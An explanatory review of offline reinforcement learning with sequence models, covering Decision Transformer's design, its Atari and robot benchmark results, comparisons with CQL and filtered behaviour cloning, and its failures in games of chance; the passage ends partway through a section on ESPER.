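# Sequence-model agents trained offline on game records, from Decision Transformer to Gato

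## Learning to act from recorded games: the basic ideas

Sequence-model agents play games by continuing a record of play, much as a language model continues a text. In 2021 and 2022 several research groups trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next action in logs of games that other players had played. To play a new game, the program gave the network the game so far and carried out the action it predicted. The program did not look ahead to compare possible futures. The best-known examples are Decision Transformer (2021), from UC Berkeley, Facebook and Google, and Gato (2022), from DeepMind.

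In experiments, whether such a network plays well depends on the game and on the records. Good play is not clear evidence of planning. The game may need little foresight, or the recorded players may have looked ahead and the network learned to reproduce their moves without doing so itself. A network trained only on prediction may also come to do some planning internally, but scores alone are not enough to tell whether it does.

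### The vocabulary, in one Atari game

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The *state* is the situation at one moment: the positions of the ball, the paddle and the remaining bricks, and the ball's direction. The agent receives an *observation*, the pixels on the screen. An *action* is one joystick or button input, such as "left". The *reward* is the number of points the game awards at that step, usually zero but positive when the ball breaks a brick. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of observations, actions and rewards from one episode of play. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in the episode, and the *return-to-go* at any moment is the sum of those still to come. A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as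 a probability distribution over actions given the state or the history of observations.

Breakout also shows why learning from rewards is difficult. Moving the paddle to save the ball scores no points immediately. The points come later, when the ball hits the wall, and by then the player has made many other movements.

### Why a fixed set of records is harder than play

Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with a high return. In its usual online form, the agent plays the game and adjusts its policy based on the results. In offline training, the agent must learn a policy from a fixed set of recorded trajectories before it plays at all. This is useful because logs are often plentiful, and because in medicine or driving a half-trained agent could do real harm by trial and error.

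A learner trained only on game records cannot test its guesses. Levine and colleagues describe its task as answering "what if" questions, because to beat the recorded players a policy must sometimes act differently from them, and the records do not contain what happens when it does. If nobody in the Breakout logs ever sent the ball through a gap at the side of the wall, to bounce along the top and clear bricks from behind, the logs contain no evidence that this scores well.

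Small errors cause a separate difficulty because they change which states the agent encounters next. Suppose a network has learned to copy a good Breakout player and moves the paddle slightly late. The ball may then bounce at an angle that never occurred in the good player's games, so the network has no examples of the new position and is more likely to make another error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard account of these compounding errors. If the network errs with probability ε at each step on the states that the expert visits, the chance of a first error within T steps is roughly Tε. That error can lead to mistakes on up to T further steps, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and an episode of 100 steps, this is up to 10 mistakes,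 compared with 0.1 if errors did not lead to further errors.

Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner play, asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner reaches, and retrains on all the data gathered so far. Under suitable conditions, the mistakes then grow only in proportion to T. They tested it on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros. But DAgger needs new play and an expert available during training, and offline training rules out both.

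The T² figure is a worst case, and later theory suggests it is less of a concern for games like Breakout. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding errors as milder when actions are discrete, as joystick inputs are, and cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that changing the training loss may remove the harmful dependence on episode length. When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, errors can grow exponentially with episode length even in a physically stable system, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025).

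Researchers do not always follow the offline rule. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that many published offline results come after extensive tuning in the real environment, and that researchers often don't report how many trials this took. Such scores overstate what a method would achieve in a single attempt.

### Four ways to get a policy from the same records

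The simplest way to learn from the records is behaviour cloning, which ignores the rewards. It trains a network to predict the recorded player's action from the state or the recent history. The network plays roughly as well as the players it copies. If the records mix beginners with experts, it learns to imitate both.

Decision Transformer uses return conditioning, which gives the network one more input, the return-to-go. This is the total reward the player went on to collect after a given state. The network learns to predict the recorded action from both the state and the return-to-go, so it can also learn from poor games, as correct examples of how to get a poor score. At play time, the user enters a high return and hopes the network will act to match it.

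Value learning asks for something different: the future return of each available action, usually written Q(s, a) for action a in state s. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning, the classic version, trains on single recorded steps. For a step in which the player took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

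where γ, the discount factor, is a number just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The estimate for one state thus leans on the estimate for the next, and value travels backwards from the broken brick to the paddle movement that caused it. It does so across trajectories as well as within them, which is how value learning can join good stretches of different games (stitching).

The problem arises because the update takes the maximum of the network's value estimates. Suppose that in state s′ every action is really worth 10 points, but the records contain only "left". The network has not been trained on the other actions there and may guess 7 for "stay" and 14 for "right". The update ignores the low guess and uses the high one, so the previous state gets a target of about 14, and the error then spreads to the state before that. An online agent would soon try "right" and discover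 the error, but an offline agent never can. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on a simulated running robot in which the agent's actual return first rose with training and then fell sharply, and more data did not generally prevent the fall.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by building pessimism into the training. Their method, CQL, minimises the following quantity, averaged over the recorded steps:

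$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2$$

The first term lowers the value estimates of all actions, the highest ones most, and raises the estimate of the recorded action a back up. Estimates for actions missing from the data are only lowered. The second term is ordinary Q-learning, with the target taken from the update above. If α is large enough, the estimated value of the resulting policy is provably very likely to be at or below its true value. CQL became the standard baseline for offline value learning, and it is the main point of comparison in the Decision Transformer experiments.

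CQL has since lost that place, at least outside Atari. On nine robot-control and maze datasets, Jackson and colleagues found two newer value-learning methods, IQL and ReBRAC, the most competitive. They left CQL out of their unified algorithm because its performance did not justify its complexity. The conservative idea is still in use. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) replaces the one-step update with a multi-step one, partly to stop the estimates from becoming too pessimistic. A win over CQL in 2021 should count as a win over the best-known method of its day.

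The last option is to learn a model of the game itself, called a world model, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. An agent can use it to plan by running several action sequences through the model, adding up the predicted rewards, and playing the first move of the best sequence. Many offline methods, however, use the model only during training, to generate synthetic play, and then deploy an ordinary policy that does not plan. The three methods of this type that Jackson and colleagues tested failed to beat behaviour cloning on any dataset outside simulated locomotion. This result is discouraging for learned models of the environment, but it is not a test of planning at decision time.

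The most important distinction for what follows is between action predictors and planning agents. An action predictor maps the history of play to an action without an explicit planning step. Behaviour cloning and return conditioning both produce action predictors. A planning agent predicts the consequences of several actions at decision time and compares them. A value learner falls in between because it compares actions using a single learned number for each, without predicting their consequences.

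An agent that plans and an agent that only maps observations to actions can behave alike. In the Super Mario Bros. experiment of Ross and colleagues, the expert was a near-optimal planner. The learner only mapped image features to button presses, so to the extent that it succeeded, it played like the expert without planning.

### Transformers and context windows

A transformer works on a sequence of *tokens*, which in language are words or pieces of words and in games can stand for observations, actions or returns. At each position, an operation called *attention* computes a weighted mixture of information from earlier positions, with weights that depend on how well the contents of the positions match. A mask blocks information from later tokens. After many layers of this, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the token that actually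 came next. To generate a sequence, the program picks a token, appends it and runs the network again. The *context window* is the stretch of sequence the network can process at once, and anything earlier has no effect on the prediction. The windows in this early work were short. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used 30 steps for most of its Atari games, or about two seconds of play at four screen frames per step.

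### Atari scores and the DQN-replay dataset

Raw points mean little across games, so researchers rescale them. The human-normalised score is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

which puts random play at 0% and a human reference player, a professional gamer in the scale that Chen and colleagues use, at 100%. If random play earned 2 points and the gamer 30, an agent with 58 points would score 200%.

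Most of the Atari work uses one dataset, DQN-replay, which Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) introduced in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained DQN, a value-learning agent from 2015 that learns by playing, five separate times on each of 60 Atari games and stored all 50 million steps of each run. The dataset therefore ranges from the play of an untrained agent to the trained agent's best. A quarter of the time, the game repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, so replaying a memorised sequence of inputs would not work well.

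With that much varied data, overestimation was manageable. Agarwal and colleagues trained value learners on the logs without a CQL-style penalty, and the best of them, REM, reached a median score of 123.8%. On their scale, 100% is the score of the fully trained DQN agent, not a human, so the figure can't be compared with human-normalised scores. It does show that a learner can outplay the agent that produced its training data. With less data, REM can do far worse than CQL. Chen and colleagues used 1% of the samples, or 500,000 steps per game, and reported human-normalised scores on Breakout of 8.9% for REM and 211.1% for CQL.

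They also trained a plain behaviour-cloning transformer on the same 1%, a first test of whether predicting the next recorded action is enough. It averaged 138.9% in Breakout, though with a wide spread over three training runs, and 85.2% in Pong. It averaged only 17.3% in Qbert and 2.1% in Seaquest, a submarine game. Breakout and Pong mostly reward fast, exact paddle control, where a program has a natural advantage over a person, so high scores there are weak evidence of foresight.

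### Returns as inputs: the work of 2019

The idea of giving a network the desired return as an input is older than its use with transformers. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed that the network take rewards as commands, of the form "get so much reward within so much time", instead of predicting them as standard methods do. Any stretch of past play is a correct example of obeying the command to get exactly the reward it produced in the time it took. A single trial of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such stretches.

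Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built a working version and explained it with a toy game small enough for a table. In the starting state, one action earns 2 points and leads to a second state, where the only move loses 1 point. The other action earns 1 point and ends the game. An agent told to get 1 point should therefore take the second action if it has one step and the first if it has two. For each state and command, the table lists the share of matching stretches in the records that began with each action. A neural network replaces the table when there are too many states to count. During play, the program subtracts each reward from the desired return and each step from the time allowed, so the command always describes what is still to be done.

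Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) independently developed nearly the same method in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. They argued that actions leading to a mediocre return are perfect training examples for a mediocre policy. Their more effective variant conditioned on how much better an action did than a learned estimate of the state's value, which reintroduces part of value learning. They still reported a significant gap between their method and the best reinforcement learning methods of the time.

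Both working systems mainly alternated between supervised learning and fresh play. They set their target returns at the upper end of what they had already achieved, so that new and better trajectories were added to the data. Kumar and colleagues also tested their reward-conditioned policies on fully off-policy problems, in which the agent gathers no new data. With a fixed set of logs, that source of improvement disappears, and the network has to rely on whatever good play the records already contain. Even so, *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies the idea's greatest success as its combination with transformers trained offline, which began with Decision Transformer.

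## Decision Transformer: asking a model for a high score

Chen and colleagues built Decision Transformer by giving a transformer the return input used in the 2019 systems, training it once on a fixed set of logs, and then asking it for a high score. They reported that it matched or beat the best value-learning methods on Atari games, simulated robots and a small grid puzzle, and they hoped sequence modelling would become a strong alternative to conventional reinforcement learning. Results from later tests were more mixed. Much of the debate since 2021 has been about whether the results have a simpler explanation, that the network does little more than copy the best episodes in its training data.

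### From a log to a move

Training starts by rewriting the logs. A raw trajectory records the reward at each step, but past rewards make a poor instruction, because the user wants to specify the score still to come. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced each reward with the return-to-go. If an episode of five steps has rewards 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, its returns-to-go are 3, 3, 3, 2, 2. The number stays at 3 until the third step pays its point, and then falls to 2. Each step becomes three tokens, in a fixed order:

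$$\hat R_1,\ s_1,\ a_1,\ \hat R_2,\ s_2,\ a_2,\ \ldots$$

Here R̂ is the return-to-go, s is the state and a is the action. The mask hides later tokens, so when the network predicts a step's action, it can use that step's return-to-go and state but not the action itself.

The network reads only the last K steps, which makes 3K tokens. A learned linear layer for each kind of token turns it into a vector of a common length, and for Atari screens a small image-processing network does this job. The three tokens of a step also share a learned vector that marks how far into the episode they come. A transformer of the GPT type then outputs a prediction of the action at the position of each state token. For games with a fixed list of moves, training minimises

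$$-\sum_t \log \pi\big(a_t \mid \hat R_{t-K+1:t},\ s_{t-K+1:t},\ a_{t-K+1:t-1}\big)$$

so it raises the probability of the action that the recorded player took, given the recent history and the score that the player went on to get. For robots, whose actions are continuous, squared error replaces the logarithm. The loss covers actions only. Chen and colleagues found that predicting states or returns as well did not improve performance. The finished network therefore produces no forecast of the next screen that a program could use to compare moves, unlike Trajectory Transformer, a system of the same year that predicts states too.

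At play time the user chooses a target return, say 3, and the program feeds it and the first state to the network. The network outputs an action, the game produces a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target and adds the new tokens to the sequence. If the rewards match those in the recorded episode, the targets are again 3, 3, 3, 2, 2. If the user asks for 5 and the rewards are the same, the targets are 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, and the episode ends two points short of the original target.

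During training, then, the return-to-go is a fact about what happened later, while during play it is only a wish. Bayes' rule explains why the wish can change the play. Leaving the earlier history aside, a network that fits the records perfectly will choose actions with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s, \hat R) \;\propto\; \beta(a \mid s)\; P(\hat R \mid s, a)$$

where β is the share of recorded players who took action a in state s, and P is the share of those who then went on to collect exactly R̂. Suppose the logs contain 100 visits to some state. The players went left 80 times, and 4 of those episodes earned 3 more points. They went right 20 times, and 10 of those earned 3 more points. Behaviour cloning goes left with probability 80%. Decision Transformer, asked for 3, goes right with probability 10/14, or 71%.

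This calculation never picks the action with the highest estimated value. Chen and colleagues conjecture that their method needs no CQL-style pessimism for this reason, because a learner that does not maximise over its own estimates cannot exploit the errors in them. But the frequencies in the formula depend on what the recorded players did next and how lucky they were, which causes problems in games of chance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore classes the method as closer to conditional behaviour cloning than to value learning, and warns that it inherits the gaps in its dataset. Training also does not determine what the network does when the user requests a return far above any in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a target as a request to extrapolate.

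### Shortest paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a problem small enough to check exactly. An agent on a directed graph of 20 nodes has to reach a goal node in as few moves as possible. Each step spent away from the goal loses the agent one point, so the return-to-go is minus the number of moves left. The training data are 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each, but a walk that happens to reach the goal still contains useful examples. If it passed through some node three moves earlier, those three moves are a route from that node to the goal, whatever moves came before.

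The agent isn't told how short the best path is, so in this experiment the network predicts return tokens as well as actions. At each node, the program multiplies the network's probability for every path length k by (T + 1 − k)¹⁰, where T = 10 is the maximum length. This weight favours a two-move path over an eight-move one by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The network's own probabilities limit this preference by ruling out lengths that are impossible from that node. The program uses the weighted probabilities to choose a length, then conditions on that length to get the next move.

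The resulting paths came close to the shortest possible. Most followed a stretch of a training walk, but 15.8% appeared in no training walk and joined pieces of different ones. This is better play than the records contain, and the model achieved it without searching the graph. The task is a favourable case, though, because moves on the graph involve no chance and the data contain on average some 500 steps per node. Choosing among predicted returns also introduces something like a value estimate. Chen and colleagues did this in no other experiment, and they set the target return by hand in the Atari and robot tests.

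### Four Atari games

Chen and colleagues trained on the 1% sample of DQN-replay for four Atari games, with three random seeds for each. The table gives human-normalised scores, with the standard deviation over the seeds. Besides the full method and CQL, it includes three variants that they ran: Decision Transformer with a one-step context, behaviour cloning with the same transformer on all the data, and the same cloning on only the best tenth of the data.

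| Game | Decision Transformer | One-step context | CQL | Cloning, all data | Cloning, best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 ± 97.5 | 73.9 ± 10 | 211.1 | 138.9 ± 61.7 | 28.5 ± 8.2 |
| Pong | 106.1 ± 8.1 | 2.5 ± 0.2 | 111.9 | 85.2 ± 20.0 | 2.5 ± 0.2 |
| Qbert | 15.4 ± 11.4 | 13.6 ± 11.3 | 104.2 | 17.3 ± 14.7 | 6.6 ± 1.7 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 ± 0.3 | 1.1 ± 0.2 |

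Chen and colleagues call their method competitive with CQL in three of the four games, which is accurate but flattering. In Breakout, it leads CQL by 56 points with a standard deviation of 97.5, so three runs can't establish which method is better. The CQL figures, copied from the CQL and REM papers, have no error bars. In Pong, the two methods are about level. In Qbert, CQL plays slightly better than the professional gamer, while Decision Transformer reaches less than a sixth of the gamer's level. Decision Transformer beats CQL in Seaquest, but both play very weakly there. Decision Transformer averaged 1,129 points, compared with 42,055 for the gamer and 68 for random play.

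Comparing Decision Transformer with cloning on all the data isolates the effect of the return input, because the two networks are otherwise the same. Asking for a high return roughly doubled the Breakout score and added about 21 points in Pong, again with wide spreads. It made no clear difference in Qbert or Seaquest.

The small dataset may explain part of the weakness. In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) trained the method on the same four games and found that five times as much data raised the average score by a factor of 2.5. Adding layers without adding data did not help and may have hurt performance.

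The history in the context window mattered a great deal. With K = 1, the network receives only the current return-to-go and the current observation, and its score in Pong falls from 106.1 to 2.5, barely better than random play. This is surprising because each observation already stacks the last four frames, which show the ball's direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that, because the data mix many policies, a stretch of recent play helps the network identify which policy it is continuing. If so, the history helps the network recognise a style of play rather than look ahead. The benefit depends on the task. Bhargava and colleagues found that Atari scores peaked at a context of 64 steps, whereas on simulated robots a context longer than one step brought no gain.

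### A key in the first room, a door in the third

Atari games that award points frequently are a poor test of whether a method can link an action to a much later reward. Chen and colleagues tested this with Key-to-Door, a grid world with three rooms in sequence. The first contains a key, the second is empty, and the third contains a door. The agent earns its only reward by reaching the door after picking up the key. The training data came from agents acting at random, which succeeded in 3.1% of episodes. The model's context window covered the whole episode.

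After training on 10,000 random episodes, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. With 1,000 episodes, the figures were 71.8% and 13.1%. Value learning has to propagate the reward backwards one step at a time, through a room where nothing relevant happens. The return-to-go is simpler to use here because it is 1 at every step of a successful episode, including the step that picks up the key.

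One variant of the model also predicted the return. Its estimated chance of success changed in response to events during the episode, and its attention weights concentrated near the moments when the agent picked up the key or reached the door. This is evidence that the network had learned which events matter for the outcome.

In the same experiment, ordinary behaviour cloning reached 95.1% when trained only on the successful episodes, and 1.6% when trained on all of them. The test therefore shows a real weakness of one-step value learning, but imitating only the successful episodes worked as well as Decision Transformer.

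### Copying the best episodes

Chen and colleagues raised this objection themselves and tested it with percentile behaviour cloning, which sorts the data by episode return, keeps the top 10%, 25% or 40%, and clones only that portion. They made the comparison on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Most of the datasets discussed here come from simulated robots that learn to run, such as the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker and HalfCheetah. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100. The "medium" datasets contain the play of a half-trained agent, the "medium-replay" datasets contain everything an agent did on the way to that level, and the "medium-expert" datasets contain equal parts half-trained and expert play.

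On eight medium and medium-replay datasets, Decision Transformer averaged 56.1 and cloning the best 10% of episodes averaged 56.7. Cloning the best 25% gave 52.7, the best 40% gave 49.4, and cloning everything gave 39.5. Knowing which episodes are good therefore matters a lot, but giving a network this information as an input works no better on average than training it only on the best 10%.

Chen and colleagues give two replies. The practical one is that finding the best percentage requires trying several in the real environment, which offline training rules out. This reply is weaker than it seems, because someone also has to choose the target return. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) followed the earlier practice and tuned the target return for every task.

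The other reply is that filtering discards most of the data, including poor episodes from which Decision Transformer can still learn how the game looks and responds to the controls. This should matter most when data are scarce, and the Atari scores fit that prediction. Cloning the best tenth of a small dataset scored 28.5% in Breakout and 2.5% in Pong, against 267.5% and 106.1% for Decision Transformer. But in all four games cloning scored highest when trained on all the data, so the fairest comparison on Atari is with unfiltered cloning, over which Decision Transformer's lead is much smaller.

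Emmons and colleagues tested the method without the transformer. They gave a plain network with two hidden layers the current state and the average reward still to come. On twelve D4RL running datasets it averaged 54.7, compared with 57.0 for Decision Transformer and 56.2 for cloning the best 10%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* interprets this as a sign that the method works because of the return input, not the transformer. That seems right for running robots, since the current state contains nearly everything the next action depends on. The collapse in Pong without a history is evidence against extending the conclusion to games played from pixels.

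In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, cloning the successful episodes scored 41.4 and Decision Transformer scored 19.8. Few of the recorded episodes succeed, and doing well often requires combining parts of several, which return conditioning is known to do poorly.

The rerun by Emmons and colleagues also reverses one of Decision Transformer's original wins over CQL. Chen and colleagues reported an average of 74.7 on nine running datasets, against 63.9 for CQL, but they again took the CQL scores from the CQL paper, which used an older, faulty version of the datasets. When Emmons and colleagues ran CQL on the corrected version, it averaged 80.6 on the same nine tasks.

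Later arguments for Decision Transformer focused on tasks with rare rewards. Bhargava and colleagues made the running datasets sparse by giving the whole return at the last step, leaving the states and actions unchanged. CQL fell from 83.6 to 40.8, while Decision Transformer fell only from 77.5 to 76.6. Plain cloning scored 38.7. They also varied the amount of data, adding episodes from best to worst. Decision Transformer never got worse as poorer episodes were added, but it needed about 20% of the data to reach its best score, while CQL needed only 5%.

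They also tested when the return input helps by removing it from Decision Transformer and comparing the two versions on a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a can. On data from learning agents of varied skill, removing the return lowered the success rate from 92.8% to 48.7%. On demonstrations by one proficient human, the rate barely changed, from 96% to 94.6%. When every recorded episode is good, the return is almost the same each time, so it gives the network no useful information.

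In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) repeated the sparse-reward experiments and added a baseline that Bhargava and colleagues had not included, cloning on filtered data. They kept the top 10% of episodes on the running tasks and the successful episodes on the robot-arm tasks, then trained a small ordinary network to clone them. The network beat Decision Transformer on 7 of the 9 running datasets, with an average score of 78.2 against 75.4. On two robot-arm tasks it succeeded 89% of the time, against 86% for Decision Transformer. It had about half as many parameters and trained in a third of the time.

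The margins are smaller than the standard deviations, which are around 6 points on the running average. The result is better evidence that the methods perform equally well than that one is superior. Even equal performance weakens the case for the method that requires more resources.

Omori and colleagues also explain why one should expect it. If the whole reward arrives at the end, the return-to-go is the same at every step of an episode. It therefore labels the episode as good or bad, and asking for a high return amounts to selecting the episodes labeled good. *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Caunhye and Jeewa, 2025) provides an unintended example. On a four-legged robot with sparse rewards and mixed medium and expert data, Decision Transformer scored 120.6, CQL 103.4 and IQL 86.0. But the sparse reward was 1 for episodes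 in the top quarter by return and 0 for all others, so the return input identified exactly which episodes to copy. Caunhye and Jeewa did not test cloning that top quarter, which would have been the natural comparison.

It is still unclear whether the network learns anything from poor episodes on these tasks. When Omori and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on only the filtered data, its average score on the running tasks fell from 75.4 to 72.9, which suggests that the discarded episodes had been of some use. On the robot-arm tasks, however, its success rate rose from 86% to 91%.

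All of the 2025 evidence comes from robots whose state is given to the network as a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. Omori and colleagues limit their question to such "raw-state robotic tasks". In an Atari game, the network has to learn to interpret the screen as well as to act, so it can learn more from poor episodes. The only comparison with filtered cloning on pixels is the original one, which used four games and three seeds.

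### How far the requested score controls the play

In principle, return conditioning should let one network play at any level the user requests, which a filter cannot do. This would be useful for matching computer opponents to a human player's skill, for example. Playing at the requested level would also be evidence that the network has learned how actions relate to scores, rather than just picked out a good subset of episodes.

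Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range and reported a high correlation between target and achieved returns on every task. The two matched almost perfectly in Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. In Seaquest, the model scored higher than the best episode in the data when given a target above that episode's return.

Others have found that the target return controls performance much more loosely. Emmons and colleagues tested their own return-conditioned network on the Walker dataset that mixes medium and expert play. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. Whatever the target, the network played at one of the two levels in its data, as if imitating one group of episodes or the other.

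Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, looked for the cause inside Decision Transformer. They trained it on a four-legged robot dataset with varied returns and requested a range of scores. For every target, the agent collected much more than requested, leaving the return-to-go far below zero. In the first attention layer, most of the weight went to state tokens and very little to return tokens. Because attention weights sum to one, more weight on the states leaves less for the returns. A redesigned network with separate attention for the returns cut the gap between requested and achieved scores by 54.9% on simulated robots and by 34.4% on Atari.

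Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested several later variants and again found a large gap between requested and achieved scores. In HalfCheetah, the requested score had almost no effect. This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect match that Chen and colleagues reported for the same robot. The plots by Chen and colleagues used medium-replay data, which cover a wide range of skill, and this choice of data may explain some of the disagreement.

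If the original network makes poor use of the return, its tie with filtered cloning may reflect a flaw in the design more than a limit of the idea. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the return tokens are redundant. The difference between two successive returns-to-go is the reward in between, and under the standard assumptions past rewards add no information to the observations and actions. Only the latest return-to-go is informative about the future. The researchers removed the return tokens from the sequence and used the latest value to adjust the network's output just before it predicts the action. The average score over nine running datasets rose by about 10%. Masking the older return tokens alone had almost no effect, so the gain came from how the return enters the network.

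Nearly half of the total improvement came from one dataset, Hopper-medium, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. Chen and colleagues had scored 65.9 by cloning the best 10% of that dataset. The 99.4 and the 65.9 come from different experiments, but a gap of more than 30 points is the best sign so far that a return input can do more on these robots than select episodes. The same group's follow-up, *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also takes the returns out of the sequence and raises the average score on a set of difficult robot-hand tasks from 32.2 to 53.1. In their one test on a game, the number puzzle 2048, the original and redesigned networks both reached the 128 tile in about 93% of attempts.

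## Luck and missing combinations: where return conditioning fails

Decision Transformer's uneven benchmark scores could come from small datasets and imperfect networks, or from return conditioning itself. In 2022, two research groups separated these explanations by working out what the method would do with unlimited data and a network that fits the data perfectly. Even then, the method can't distinguish luck from good play, and it generally can't combine the good parts of different games into a better game.

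### What a perfectly trained model does

Bayes' rule again gives the choices of a network that fits unlimited data perfectly. When the user requests a return g in state s, the network weights β(a|s), the recorded share of action a, by P(g|s,a), the share of those visits that led to g. Dividing by P(g|s), the share of all visits to s that led to g, turns the weights into probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

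Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, base their analysis on this formula. The model multiplies each action's recorded probability by the fraction, which is above 1 if the action preceded the requested return more often than usual and below 1 if less often. The formula does not include the action's average return, which value learning estimates.

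A bad action can look good because of luck, and a good one can look bad because the players who chose it later blundered.

### A gamble that more data cannot fix

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) isolates the effect of chance in a game with a single move. The player chooses between a safe action that always pays 1 point and two gambles. The first gamble pays 1 point half the time and loses points otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The second is worse on average and never pays exactly 1. The recorded player chose among the three actions at random, with equal probability.

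Suppose the user requests a return of 1. In the records, the share of episodes with that return is 1/3 × 1 from the safe action plus 1/3 × 1/2 from the first gamble, or 1/2 in total. The formula then gives

$$\pi(\text{gamble}\mid 1)=\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1/2}{1/2}=\frac{1}{3},\qquad \pi(\text{safe}\mid 1)=\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{1/2}=\frac{2}{3}$$

and the average result is −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17. The user has requested exactly what the safe action guarantees, and the model loses points on average. A larger request makes things worse. The safe action never pays more than 1, so any higher return in the records came from a gamble, and the model will gamble every time.

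This happens because a request for a return of 1 selects only the episodes in which the gamble won. Episodes in which it lost have a different return, so they don't affect the choice. More data doesn't help, because it only brings the network's frequencies closer to the exact ones used in the calculation. Value learning avoids the mistake by averaging all of each action's outcomes before comparing actions, so it compares −2.5 with 1.

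Filtered cloning, the simple baseline that matched Decision Transformer on running robots, has the same weakness as return conditioning because lucky gambles pass the filter along with safe choices. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove almost the same guarantee for both methods, and both proofs require a game with very little randomness.

### Connect Four and 2048

Paster and colleagues tested the prediction on this game and two harder ones. They compared Decision Transformer with CQL and with their own fix, ESPER. The table gives average returns at the best target setting, with standard deviations over three seeds. The highest possible average is 1 in every game.

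| Game | CQL | Decision Transformer | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 1.00 ± 0.00 | −0.02 ± 0.24 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.61 ± 0.05 | 0.80 ± 0.07 | 0.99 ± 0.03 |
| 2048 | 0.70 ± 0.09 | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.81 ± 0.06 |

In the Connect Four test, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The opponent plays perfectly, except that it fails to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time when that is its best reply. The agent can force a win by playing perfectly, or it can stack four pieces in the rightmost column and hope that the opponent doesn't block. Half the training games came from a near-perfect player and half from one that only stacked.

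Return conditioning beat CQL in Connect Four, so value learning isn't always better when chance is involved. But this result is uncertain, because Paster and colleagues also write that the return-conditioned agent could not score above 0.2, which contradicts their table. A version with a plain network instead of a transformer scored 0.24, so the lead over CQL holds at most for the transformer.

A rough calculation makes the higher figure plausible. If stacking wins one game in five and careful play always wins, careful players account for five-sixths of the recorded wins. A model asked for a win would then stack in one game in six and average about 0.73. The calculation does not explain why the plain network did so much worse.

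2048 is a sliding puzzle in which equal tiles merge into larger ones and a new tile appears at a random place after every move. Paster and colleagues ended each game as soon as the player made a 128 tile, which earned the only reward. Their records mixed random play with a trained agent's games. Decision Transformer made the tile in 57% of games, and it did no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them. In the 2026 experiments with redesigned return inputs, however, the original network reached the same tile in about 93% of attempts. How much ignoring luck hurts performance may therefore depend heavily on who played the recorded games. If nearly all the players were good, few of the recorded successes are lucky.

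### ESPER: requesting an average

The repair rests on a theorem about which outcomes a user can reliably request. Let z be the requested outcome. With unlimited data and a network that sees the whole history, the model achieves z every time if and only if

$$P(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1})=P(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1},z)$$

In words, knowing the outcome must not change the odds of what the game does next. Conditioning on a return of 1 violates this requirement in the gambling game, because the gamble normally wins half the time but always wins in episodes with a return of 1.

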